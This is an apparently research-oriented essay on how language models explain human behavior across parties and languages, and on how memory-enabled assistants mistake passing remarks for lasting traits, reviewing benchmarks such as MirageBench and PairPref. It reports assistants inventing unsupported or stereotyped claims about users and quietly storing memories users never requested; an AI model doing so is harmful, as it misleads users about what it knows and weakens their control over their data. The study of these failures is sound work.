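None of these experiments had a model explain, in its own voice, why people on one side of a dispute hold their views. Researchers could start with Waytz and colleagues' questions and ask a model how much love and hate motivate each American party. Since the model belongs to neither party, they would look for answers that differ between the parties or change with the user's party. They could also ask, in separate conversations, what motivates Republicans and what Republicans would say motivates them. The $12 bonus may have blurred these two questions for Waytz and colleagues' participants.

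Most of the reasons people have for a political view involve neither love nor hate. A broader test would ask the model open questions and sort the reasons it gives into five categories. To use an invented example, it could ask why many people oppose a government health insurance plan, and then why others support it.

| Category | Why people oppose the plan | Why people support the plan |
|---|---|---|
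| Ignorance | They don't know what it covers | They don't know what it costs |
| Self-interest | They have good insurance through work | They have no insurance |
| Hostility | They don't want people they dislike to benefit | They want to punish the rich |
| Values | They think people should choose their own coverage | They think society owes everyone care |
| Evidence | They have read about long waits under similar plans | They have read about lower costs under similar plans |

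Researchers can ask a model why people on each side hold their views, then have people sort its reasons into five categories: evidence, values, ignorance, self-interest and hostility. A model that had absorbed one side's naive realism would attribute that side's views to evidence and values, and the other side's to ignorance and self-interest. A model that had absorbed the motive-attribution asymmetry would attribute one side's views to hostility more often than the other's. The people sorting the reasons may have the same biases, so the researchers should use sorters from both parties and check where they disagree. They should also ask the model to divide 100 points among the categories, because a cautious model might mention all five without showing how much weight it gives each.

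A model may be right to explain the two sides' views differently, because on some issues one side really does know less or has more money at stake. Comparing parties would also miss the error of a model that attributes everyone's views to sincere values and careful reading, even when less flattering reasons are more likely. Researchers could partly control for real differences between the sides by inventing a policy and changing only which party supports it, so that the evidence for the policy stays the same. But a model may still have good grounds for expecting the parties to differ, so this test would detect sensitivity to party labels more reliably than it would detect mistakes.

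Researchers need to know why people hold a view before they can call an explanation of it wrong. Asking them is not enough, because people often don't know their own reasons or prefer a flattering one, and asking their opponents is even less reliable. Experiments can test some of the categories. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 opponents of the health plan and give a random half an accurate summary of what it covers and costs, while the other half read about something unrelated. If 60 of the 500 who read the summary come to support the plan, compared with 10 of the other 500, then about 10 percent of opponents held their view because they lacked information.

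In similar experiments, researchers could tell some opponents of the plan that many people in the other party also dislike it, to see whether hostility toward that party was part of their reason. To test self-interest, they could offer a version that lets people keep their insurance through work. Values are harder to vary, so the researchers might instead look at whether someone opposes government programs even when she would gain from them.

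These results would not add up to 100 percent. A person may have two reasons that are each enough to keep her opposed, so removing one would not change her mind. Someone who first opposed the plan out of ignorance may have since found better reasons, so the 10 percent would understate how often opposition began with ignorance. It is safer, then, to have the model predict the result of each experiment than to compare its 100 points with the findings. If it predicts that 40 percent of opponents would change their minds after reading the summary, it overestimates how much of their opposition depends on missing facts. If it correctly predicts 10 percent but still tells users that opponents are mostly uninformed, its explanation is less fair to them than its prediction.

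## Whose way of explaining behavior do language models learn?

In *Culture and Cause* (1994), the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how English- and Chinese-language newspapers explained two mass shootings in the United States. In one, a Chinese physics student killed his doctoral adviser and others after failing to win an academic prize. In the other, an American mail carrier killed the supervisor who had fired him. English-language papers tended to attribute the killings to the men's characters, including their psychological problems. Chinese-language papers published in the United States paid more attention to circumstances, such as tense relationships.

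Language models learn from articles like these. A model might pick up the habits of whichever culture produced most of its training text, or its habits might change with the language of the prompt.

### How people in different countries explain behavior

Joan Miller had found a similar contrast in 1984, when she asked Americans and Hindus in India to explain other people's behavior. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on her data, shows the share of explanations citing personality or attitude among all those that cite either the person or the situation. The share was higher for Americans, and the gap between the countries was wider for adults than for children. People therefore seem to learn much of the difference as they grow up, and a model could learn it from what those adults write.

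Morris and Peng also asked American and Chinese physics students at American universities to rate possible causes of the shootings. Nine causes concerned the killer's character and 19 concerned his circumstances. The American students gave more weight to character than the Chinese students did, and less to circumstances.

*華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (連, 朱 and colleagues, 2006; on whether Chinese people are free of the attribution errors found in the West) suggests that this result may have had other causes. Students living abroad may notice outside pressures more because they face so many themselves. The two stories also differed in more than the killer's nationality. The researchers therefore gave 88 students in Taiwan four versions, telling each story with a Taiwanese killer and with an American one. The table shows how important these students considered the two kinds of cause, on a scale from 1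 to 7.

| Killer | Causes in his character | Causes in his circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
| Taiwanese mail carrier | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American mail carrier | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Overall, the Taiwanese students rated character as more important than circumstances, contrary to what Morris and Peng's account predicts. The story affected their ratings more than the killer's nationality did. They rated character almost one point higher for the student than for the mail carrier.

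This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese people generally explain behavior by circumstances more than by character, but it doesn't show that they explain it as Americans do, because no Americans took part. Americans might have rated character even higher. The comparison between the two columns also depends on which causes the researchers listed. A few implausible circumstances would lower the second column's average even if everyone thought circumstances mattered a great deal.

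Evidence from newspapers is also mixed. *News reporting in the West and the East* compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun* and found that they differed in how much they explained adult crime by character, but found no difference in their coverage of youth crime or media scandals.

Taking sides affects explanations in Taiwan too. 連 and colleagues asked students why James Soong lost the 2000 presidential election. His supporters rated his personal failings as less important than other students did (58 against 69 on a scale from 0 to 100) and circumstances as more important (50 against 40). The two groups gave nearly identical ratings to the failings of another losing candidate, whom neither group had supported.

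### What it means to pay attention to the situation

The Taiwanese researchers point out that noticing circumstances leads people to infer less about character only when those circumstances encourage the act. When circumstances discourage the act, noticing them gives people reason to infer more. Killing one's teacher violates a strong norm in any society, and an especially strong one in the Confucian tradition. Someone who is very aware of that norm has more reason to think that the killer was an unusual person.

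Walker and colleagues' model of the museum visitor gives the same result. An experiment by Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett, which 連 and colleagues describe, suggests that Koreans pay more attention than Americans to circumstances of both kinds. Participants predicted how many people would lend a stranger the bus fare. Koreans expected more people to lend it than Americans did when those people had plenty of change, and fewer when they had only enough for themselves.

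Studies of constrained essays and similar tasks show where the cultures differ. In a 1999 study, students in Taiwan and Hong Kong inferred attitudes and abilities from behavior about as much as American students did. In another study, Choi and Nisbett told Koreans and Americans that an essay's author had been assigned a position, and both groups still inferred the author's attitude from the essay. But when participants first had to write an essay for an assigned side, using the same arguments, the Koreans inferred less than the Americans. A similar exercise had made no systematic difference to the Americans in Jones and Harris's debate experiment.

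In Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002), Japanese and American participants who read a long, persuasive essay both inferred that its author believed it. When the essay was short and unpersuasive, the Japanese participants made this inference less strongly than the Americans. A weak essay suggests that the author was only doing what he had been told, so the Japanese participants' reaction may be more sensible.

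These results fit *Culture and Causal Cognition*, which describes East Asians as explaining behavior by interactions between a person's dispositions and the context, so they do infer traits. The difference between cultures appears mainly when something draws attention to the constraint, and people in some cultures seem to need less of a reminder.

Rationalization may vary between cultures too. *Cultural Variations in Cognition* cites a 1997 study by Heine and Lehman in which Japanese participants, unlike Westerners, did not seem to reduce dissonance by bringing their opinions into line with what they had done. If that is right, people's written accounts of their own choices may be distorted in different ways in different languages.

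### Questionnaires about thinking style

Psychologists call thinking holistic if it focuses on context and relationships, and analytic if it focuses on separate objects and their properties. In *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 24-item questionnaire about thinking style, ten times each. On a scale where 7 is the most holistic, GPT-3.5 averaged 5.35 and GPT-4 averaged 5.01, compared with 4.87 for 702 people in an earlier study. GPT-4's average was modestly higher than the human average, by about 0.3 human standard deviations.

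Only six of the 24 items concern the causes of behavior, and the reported score combines them with items about attention, change and contradiction. Answers to another questionnaire suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to agree with almost anything. Its average agreement with statements about being independent was 6.98 out of 7. It also agreed more than people do with statements about being connected to others (5.85 against 4.81), which are meant to express the contrasting view of oneself.

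None of these tests included a question about why a particular person did something. Even in people, a general questionnaire can be a poor guide to such judgments. In the 1999 study of students in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United States, how strongly students held collectivist or individualist values was unrelated to how much they inferred from someone's behavior.

### The same questions in English and Chinese

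In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang asked models to explain behavior. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, a Chinese model, the same tasks in English and Chinese, 100 times in each language. In one task, the models read short stories and rated how much a person's behavior was due to personality or to the environment. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that the models attributed behavior more to the situation and less to disposition in Chinese than in English. Zhang and Lu told him that the effects across their tasks were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science.

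Those standards come from studies of people. If a model's repeated answers barely vary, as with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, even a tiny shift can count as large. Repeating a question 100 times shows only that the model would give similar answers to that question again. Researchers need to test more stories to learn whether the shift extends to other behavior.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the original study used only 12 stories for this task and did not publish them. They wrote 30 of their own and tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. Each model rated four statements about each story on a seven-point scale. They found no overall effect of language. Qwen3's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were about 0.18 points lower. The other five models' ratings differed by at most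 0.03 points.

Sun and Wang's design may have hidden a real effect. Their published instructions told models to rely only on what the scenario stated, to assume nothing about personality or the environment, and to answer 4 if the evidence was lacking. But cultural habits matter most when an observer has to fill such gaps. Sun and Wang also say the models answered in the role of an "average Chinese person." Lu and his colleagues had found that a similar instruction in English moved answers toward the Chinese pattern, so using it in both languages could remove the difference. However, Sun and Wang report that a version without a role gave similar results, which weakens this objection. The paper also gives only a single average difference for each model, apparently combining ratings of character and circumstances, so Qwen3's higher ratings may only mean that it agreed more with every statement.

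### A coworker who is always late

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for causes in the individual and causes in the group. (Kaiping Peng, who studied the shootings with Morris, is a co-author.) GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 read about a team with an important project and a member who kept turning up late, then rated ten possible causes, 100 times in each language. The researchers combined the ratings into the two scores, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

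| Average over | Individual causes | Group causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, English prompts | 4.74 | 2.93 |
| Both models, Chinese prompts | 4.68 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o, both languages | 4.67 | 2.81 |
| ERNIE 4.5, both languages | 4.75 | 3.17 |

The Chinese prompts lowered the individual score by 0.06 points and raised the group score by 0.12 on a seven-point scale. Both changes were in the direction one would expect from studies of people. They were equal to 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations of the models' own answers. The Taiwanese students who explained the shootings also used a seven-point scale, and their ratings of character had standard deviations between 0.72 and 1.18, so a shift of 0.06 would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation of their ratings. The comparison is rough because the stories and causes were different, but a difference this small between two groups of people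 would be very hard to notice.

The models' preference for individual causes was much larger than the effect of language. Individual causes scored 1.81 points above group causes in English and 1.63 points above in Chinese. This preference may not reflect the correspondence bias, because the story describes one team member who is repeatedly late, which is a good reason to suspect that the cause lies with him. The group score can also reflect a team's disposition, such as being disorganized, rather than only its circumstances. Hu and colleagues based the task on a study that compared explanations by individual and group dispositions.

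The two versions of the story also differ in wording. The English version describes "Z", who "consistently showed up late," while the Chinese version gives the coworker an ordinary name, Xiao Li, and says he is often late for meetings. "Consistently" suggests a lasting trait more strongly than "often" does, so the wording alone might explain a shift of 0.06 points. Researchers could test this by giving the models an English story with "often" and a Chinese one with "consistently."

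### Language, country or later training

If Chinese prompts activated a general Chinese way of thinking, a model should shift in the same direction on different tasks. Hu and colleagues also asked the models which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky, because it flies there, and Americans tend to pair it with the dog, because both are animals. Averaged over the two models, the prompt language made almost no difference (7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, where higher scores mean more pairings of the East Asian kind). But ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. The averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, which follows the human pattern.

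On the story about the late coworker, ERNIE gave individual causes more weight in English than in Chinese, as people would, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. So each model followed the human pattern on only one of the two tasks, which is hard to explain by a cultural mindset that comes with the language.

The developer's country does not explain the behavior any better. ERNIE gave group causes more weight than GPT-4o did, but it also gave individual causes slightly more weight. Sun and Wang objected to the original study because two models differ in far more than their developers' nationality. When they compared four models from each country, they found no significant difference between the countries in how language affected the models' explanations of behavior.

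Hu and colleagues suggest that later training may conceal what models learned from text in different languages. They asked the models to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally feel various emotions. With English prompts, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the maximum score of 5 in every run. The researchers attribute this to training on human ratings, which could teach a model to sound like a relentlessly positive assistant. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. The models' explanations of lateness were also not similarly uniform, so the suggestion may not apply to attribution even if it is right about emotions.

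The evidence suggests that the language of the prompt can change how some models explain some behavior, but the direction and size of the change depend on the model and the task. Nobody has shown that current models reproduce the differences found among people, or that they consistently favor one culture's explanations.

A general test of thinking style would not show whose way of explaining behavior a model has learned. GPT-4o chose more holistic pairs than ERNIE did, yet gave less weight to group causes when it explained why someone was late. Researchers therefore need to examine the judgments themselves. Xu and Hu (2026) do this for mental illness in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*. They find that GPT-4o and Qwen3 express more stigma about it in Chinese than in English, then examine whether language also affects decisions, such as whether the models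 detect stigma in a text.

To test attribution, researchers could translate the scenario about the bus company employee who publishes a letter at her manager's request. Comparing the model's answers in the two languages would show whether language changes its estimates of how many people comply or only its conclusions about the employee. Speakers of each language should answer the same questions, and the company should be in the same city in both versions, since employees in Shanghai and Chicago may differ in how readily they comply.

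### One act, different inferred values

People in different cultures can explain behavior differently without being wrong. Where family or employers exert more pressure, observers are right to infer less about a person's character from an act that complies with it. A model that assumes the same pressure everywhere will misread people in some places, even if its assumption is accurate for the people who wrote most of its training text.

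Suppose a man turns down a job abroad and stays near his parents, and a machine has to infer whether he prefers living at home. In this example, where all the figures are invented, half of the people in his position prefer home. If nobody pressures them, 90 percent of those who prefer home stay, and so do 10 percent of those who would rather leave. Where families expect their children to stay, 99 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second stay.

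| What he does | Probability that he prefers what he chose, without pressure | With family pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Leaves | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A machine that assumes there is no pressure to stay will be confident that the man who stayed wanted to, and might stop showing him jobs abroad. If it assumes strong pressure instead, it will remain uncertain about what he wanted. It will also learn more from someone who leaves, just as an observer who knows about a strong norm learns more from someone who breaks it.

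The figures don't address the harder question of whether to treat the family's expectation as pressure at all. The man may want to leave and stay only to avoid a quarrel. Or he may believe that a good son stays, in which case doing his duty is one of his values, and a machine that discounted it would be wrong about what he values. Watching him stay doesn't reveal which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the choice between them a normative assumption, and people brought up in different places may choose differently.

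According to *Not That Important Why You Did It*, how people explain a crime influences how severely they punish the offender and whether they expect rehabilitation to work. A language model that summarizes a case for a judge may therefore influence the sentence through the cause it presents for the crime.

Developers can change a model's default. Lu and his colleagues moved English answers toward the Chinese pattern by telling the model it was an average person born and living in China. But such an instruction is a request to simulate a typical member of a group, and the man deciding whether to leave home may not be typical. A model could instead ask him what his family expects and whether he agrees with them.

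## What do assistants that remember their users get wrong about them?

If the man who stayed near his parents tells an assistant with memory what his family expects of him, the assistant can take those expectations into account months later, even if he doesn't mention them again. But such context can also be lost, because assistants usually store short statements about a user without the conversation around them.

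### From a remark to a trait

In a typical assistant with memory, a model picks out statements in a conversation that may be useful later and stores them as short entries or works them into a running summary. When the user makes a new request, the system looks up entries, often those closest in meaning to the request, and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers much as if the user had just repeated those statements.

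ChatGPT uses a tool named "bio" to store, update and delete memory entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines 2,050 of these entries from participants' conversation histories. Around February 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers," and said they could teach it something new just by saying it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which quotes that page, found that only 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command. ChatGPT made the rest on its own from ordinary conversation. Users may still have control because they can delete entries, but they have little reason to look for an entry they never asked for.

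Suppose a user with an upset stomach asks for dinner ideas and mentions, "I'm eating plain food this week." The assistant stores this as "User prefers plain food." Two months later, she asks where to hold her birthday dinner. The assistant retrieves the entry because it and her question are both about food, and recommends a restaurant with a mild menu. When it stored her remark, the assistant dropped "this week" and recorded what she was eating as what she likes. People who show the correspondence bias similarly infer a disposition from an act, but here a careless summary is enough to cause the error.

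Her remark may even be evidence against a lasting preference, because people seldom announce what they always do. To use invented figures, suppose 100 of 1,000 users generally prefer plain food, and 2 of them make such a remark in a given month. Of the other 900, 45 make it because they are ill or recovering. Then 2 of the 47 people who made the remark, or about 4 percent, generally prefer plain food, compared with 10 percent of all users. An assistant that stored the preference for all 47 would be wrong about 45 of them.

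*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which holds facts extracted from what the user wrote, from inference, which draws conclusions from those facts. The mistake about plain food could happen at either stage. A model might drop "this week" when it shortens the remark, or it might store the remark correctly and later conclude that she dislikes spice. Keeping the user's exact words would prevent only the first mistake.

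### Claims that nothing supports

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference, which means making claims about a user that the user's own statements don't support. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A model sees only three statements by a user, for example that he works as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. It then performs six tasks for him, such as choosing a birthday gift.

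Twelve models produced 143,616 claims about the personas. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified each claim as restating the evidence, extending it by one reasonable step, relying on a stereotype, or having no basis. The last two categories count as over-inference. A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

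Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B. On average, 41.6 percent of claims were over-inferences, made up of 31.1 percent that were invented and 10.5 percent that were based on stereotypes. The over-inference rate was 37.0 percent for personas who defied the stereotype of their occupation, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively, and 44.8 percent for those who fitted it.

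The task made a large difference, as the combined results for all 12 models show.

| Task | Stereotyped | Invented | All over-inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
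| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Describing an unseen apartment requires guessing, and a persuasive letter of recommendation needs achievements that the three statements don't contain. The instructions also told the models to be "specific and personalized." Without the apartment and letter tasks, the overall rate would fall from about 42 to 34 percent. The lower figure still includes claims that the request implied, such as that someone who asked for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. The benchmark therefore shows that models readily guess missing details when a task encourages it, but it doesn't measure what share of an assistant's stored memories is false.

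The models were much more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer from the three statements. The judge found 0.7 to 4.6 percent of those inferences incorrect. A user who asks for a guess about her apartment knows the answer is a guess, but the harm comes if the assistant later stores "lives in a modern apartment" as a fact.

An assistant could check its own claims before it stores them. When the models sorted their own claims into the same categories as the judge, Qwen3-8B labeled only 13 percent as over-inference, while the judge labeled 49 percent. Kimi-K2.5 labeled 58 percent, and the judge 43. Across the 12 models, those that labeled fewer of their own claims as over-inference tended to over-infer more (rank correlation −0.60), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no relationship. Self-checks were more useful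 for picking out a single model's worse answers, with scores from 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A small pilot tracked what happens when models keep such claims. Each model held eight rounds of conversation with each of two personas and updated a stored profile after every message. GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4 percent of its entries per round, and its profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its entries each time, so its profiles stayed at about 15 attributes.

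The researchers partly caused the growth by prompting the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But that instruction doesn't explain why the models failed to correct mistakes. Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile after the persona described visiting a big city for the first time. Two personas are too few to show how common such failures are.

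### True preferences in the wrong situation

A stored preference can be accurate but irrelevant to a request. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help him sleep. Their test pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. People and models decide whether the assistant should ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate.

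When a request came with a single preference that the assistant should ignore, people answered correctly 86 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 percent, GPT-5 12 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 percent, even though the prompt asked the models to judge whether the memory applied. Qwen, the smallest model, did worst, so these figures hardly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results for prompts with three to eight irrelevant preferences fit that conclusion better. GPT-5 never ignored them all, while Qwen did so 12 percent of the time and people 75 percent.

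Newer models have the same difficulty. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the stored preference and the request stay the same but the circumstances change. In one pair, the stored preference is for hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user wants help choosing a drink at a market stall. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the second.

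Claude Opus 5 chose well from four replies, picking the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the cheap coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Picked suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
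|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 75% | 18% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 92% | 4% |

The stored preferences caused most of this behavior. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra's written answers scored 67 for following a preference in situations where the model should have set it aside, compared with 11 without the memory entries. The exact scores are less certain, because another model graded the answers. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option with the preference and one without it, which a cautious assistant might reasonably do.

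These models give a lasting preference too much weight and the present circumstances too little. This resembles overrating character when explaining behavior, but recommending a coffee is a different task from explaining why someone bought one. Claude's choice among the four replies suggests it could recognize the sensible coffee order, but when it wrote its own reply, it apparently treated the preference as a requirement.

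Assistants also underuse what they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but failed to act on it. Telling assistants to rely less on memory might therefore reduce overuse but make this failure more common.

### What users object to

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own conversation histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and considered 77 percent of them accurate. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

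Several of the errors occurred because the system ignored why someone had written a message. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the system inferred a personal interest in acting. A third complained that the system had turned a single request into a pattern: "I only asked you one time." In each case, the system took a message prompted by a situation, such as a job application or a class, as evidence of something lasting about the person.

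Participants didn't always want the system to keep accurate inferences either. Of the 166 they rated accurate, they judged 23 not useful for the system to know. Who would use an inference mattered even more, with average comfort at 3.75 for the AI platform using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on it. Participants wanted ways to correct false inferences, restrict the use of sensitive ones, and let temporary ones expire.

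The researchers generated the inferences with their own system, so the study shows what a model could conclude from these histories, not what ChatGPT had stored. They also counted an inference as accurate only if the user agreed with it. A participant who denies that she worries about status may be mistaken or embarrassed, since people are often poor judges of their own motives. She is much more reliable about whether she was doing homework or had asked about something only once.

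### Testing whether memory turns situations into traits

None of these studies measures how often an assistant mistakes a passing circumstance for a lasting trait. MirageBench checks whether a claim has support, and its standard can be lenient toward this error. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a persona writes that it is 4 a.m. after a night of watching anime, and adds "oops." The benchmark treats "the user might be a night owl" as a reasonable inference, although "oops" suggests a lapse from the user's usual habits. The tests of overused preferences start from preferences that are lasting, so they can't detect the error.

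*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) analyzes 5,001 psychological profiles of people in particular contexts and attributes 72 to 74 percent of the variation to differences within the same person and the rest to differences between people. If that is typical, a single message is a poor guide to someone's lasting character. The study also found that models reply in nearly the same way whatever state the user is in, but it did not test what an assistant would store after the conversation.

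*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) does test memory. It tracks 14 preferences about how an assistant should interact with a user, separately for work and personal life, and checks whether the assistant applies the right one in each context. This can reveal when an assistant applies a preference in the wrong context, but the preferences tested are lasting ones, unlike eating plain food for a week.

A direct test would vary only the reason for a user's behavior, keep the behavior the same, and check what the assistant stores. The tester would also ask the assistant to recommend a restaurant two days later and again two months later.

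| What the user writes | Suitable restaurant after two days | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm eating plain food this week." | Plain food | No restriction |
| "I'm eating plain food until my stomach settles." | Plain food | Ask whether she has recovered |
| "I've always preferred plain food." | Plain food | Plain food |

An assistant that recommends plain food in every case has mistaken a temporary circumstance for a trait, while one that never recommends it has lost useful information. To find out whether an error comes from storing memories or using them, researchers could also give the model a correct entry they wrote themselves, including the date and the words "this week." If the model still recommended plain food two months later, the fault would lie in how it uses memories.

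### Keeping the circumstances with the statement

An obvious remedy is to store the reason and the date, for example "Said on March 3 that she was eating plain food this week because of an upset stomach." Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a model to write memories roughly this way. Each entry contains a claim, its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. In their example, a user's bland diet affects what the assistant orders for dinner, but an instruction about oat milk for one delivery does not.

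The labels alone helped only a little. The researchers trained a second version to write plain bullet points without the evidence, scope and status labels. On multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change, the labeled entries improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when Qwen3.5 answered and 1.9 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. On practical tasks such as ordering deliveries, the labels raised average scores slightly, but the plain version succeeded in all four attempts more often (17 versus 13 percent with Qwen3.5). These benchmarks cover many kinds of preference, so the labels could help more with temporary circumstances than the overall scores show.

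*VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test of assistants in cars, also suggests that information about time helps. On questions about changed preferences, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49 with a simple store of labels and values and 71 with Supermemory, a system that keeps more information about when things happened. Its score on user corrections rose from 67 to 74. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the information about time may not explain the whole gain.

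Another approach is to filter out passing states before an assistant stores them as preferences. *MemBubble* (2026) uses a prompt that excludes temporary emotions and physical or mental states. *PGMem* (2026) uses an "in general" test, under which a trait should still be true when someone asks the user about herself with no particular time or place in mind. Both methods would exclude a user's remark that she wants plain food while she is ill. But the remark still matters if she asks for dinner the next day, so an assistant also needs somewhere to keep temporary facts.

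Assistants could make temporary facts expire automatically. "This week" gives an end date, but "until my stomach settles" does not, and an assistant that guesses too short a period may recommend a curry to someone who is still ill. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study asked for expiry, but the study did not test whether it improves answers.

The evidence for user correction is better. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes 200 cases in which an event in a user's life changes an earlier preference. When the conversations only implied the change, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 76 cases. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change corrected 33 of these, but six other answers changed in the opposite direction. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same addition corrected 27 of 47 such errors. In the 109 cases where the event was the only evidence of the change, the added sentence raised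 Astra's accuracy from 20 to 47 percent and Argon's from 51 to 63 percent.

Users can correct only the stored claims they can see. Sun and colleagues propose labeling each claim as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. They did not test the proposal, but the labels would let a user find the assistant's guesses without checking every entry. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing the original messages beside each inference, so the user with the upset stomach would see that "prefers plain food" came from one remark about one week.

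Better entries still leave the model to decide when they apply. Feng and colleagues built a system, RP-Reasoner, that considers several things the user might want and asks how well the request fits each one. It weighs them by a version of Bayes' rule:

probability of a goal, given the request and the memory ∝ probability of making this request with that goal × probability of the goal, given the memory

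Someone who wanted energetic music would probably not ask for help sleeping, so the request counts against that goal even if the stored preference favors it. The system ranks the possible goals on each factor instead of calculating exact probabilities. Feng and colleagues report that it fixed about 80 percent of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

Simply warning a model helps less. *PairPref* tested a warning that a preference can be true without applying to the present request. With the warning, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations in 54 percent of pairs, down from 71 percent, and wrote suitable answers to both in only 27 percent. If an entry is old and the answer depends on it, an assistant could ask the user whether it is still true, for example whether she is still eating plain food.

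## How would these errors change the values a machine infers?

Suppose an employee often stays late at the office and has written in the company newsletter that she loves her work. An AI assistant that plans shifts has to infer how much she wants to be there. It could overlook the pressure from a manager who watches people leave, or it could put too much trust in what she wrote. We can use invented figures to work out how far each error would move its conclusion.

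### Neglected circumstances

When the manager is watching, 88 percent of the staff stay late. That is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, on the log-odds scale that Walker and colleagues used for the museum visitor, where situation and disposition add up. For now, we treat the staff as alike. If the manager's presence contributes 1.5, the staff's disposition to stay contributes the other 0.5, and 62 percent would stay with nobody watching. An observer who attributes only 0.5 to the manager's presence has to attribute 1.5 to disposition, and so expects 82 percent to stay with nobody watching.

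The observer overestimates disposition by 1.0, the amount of pressure it overlooked. An assistant with this belief would expect 20 more people in every hundred to stay voluntarily than actually would.

### Trusted words

Now suppose that 30 percent of the staff love the work. Of these, 90 percent would say so in the newsletter, but so would 60 percent of the rest, because the manager reads it. Out of 1,000 employees, 270 who love the work and 420 who don't would write that they do. Her statement should therefore raise the probability that she loves it from 30 to 39 percent:

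270 / (270 + 420) ≈ 0.39

A reader who thinks that only 10 percent of the rest would write this expects 70 such statements instead of 420, and calculates 270/340, or 79 percent. The arithmetic is correct. The error comes entirely from a false belief about how many people praise work they don't love, and the newsletter doesn't contain that number.

### Both errors at once

To combine the two errors, we need to know how staying late depends on loving the work. Suppose that when the manager is watching, 95 percent of employees who love the work stay late and 85 percent of the others do, or 88 percent overall. An observer who underrates the manager's pressure by 1.0 would expect only 87 and 68 percent to stay. The table shows how likely each observer thinks it is that an employee loves her work, given that she stayed one night and wrote the statement.

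| | Knows that 60% of the rest would write it | Thinks that 10% would |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the manager's pressure correctly | 42% | 81% |
| Underrates it by 1.0 | 45% | 83% |

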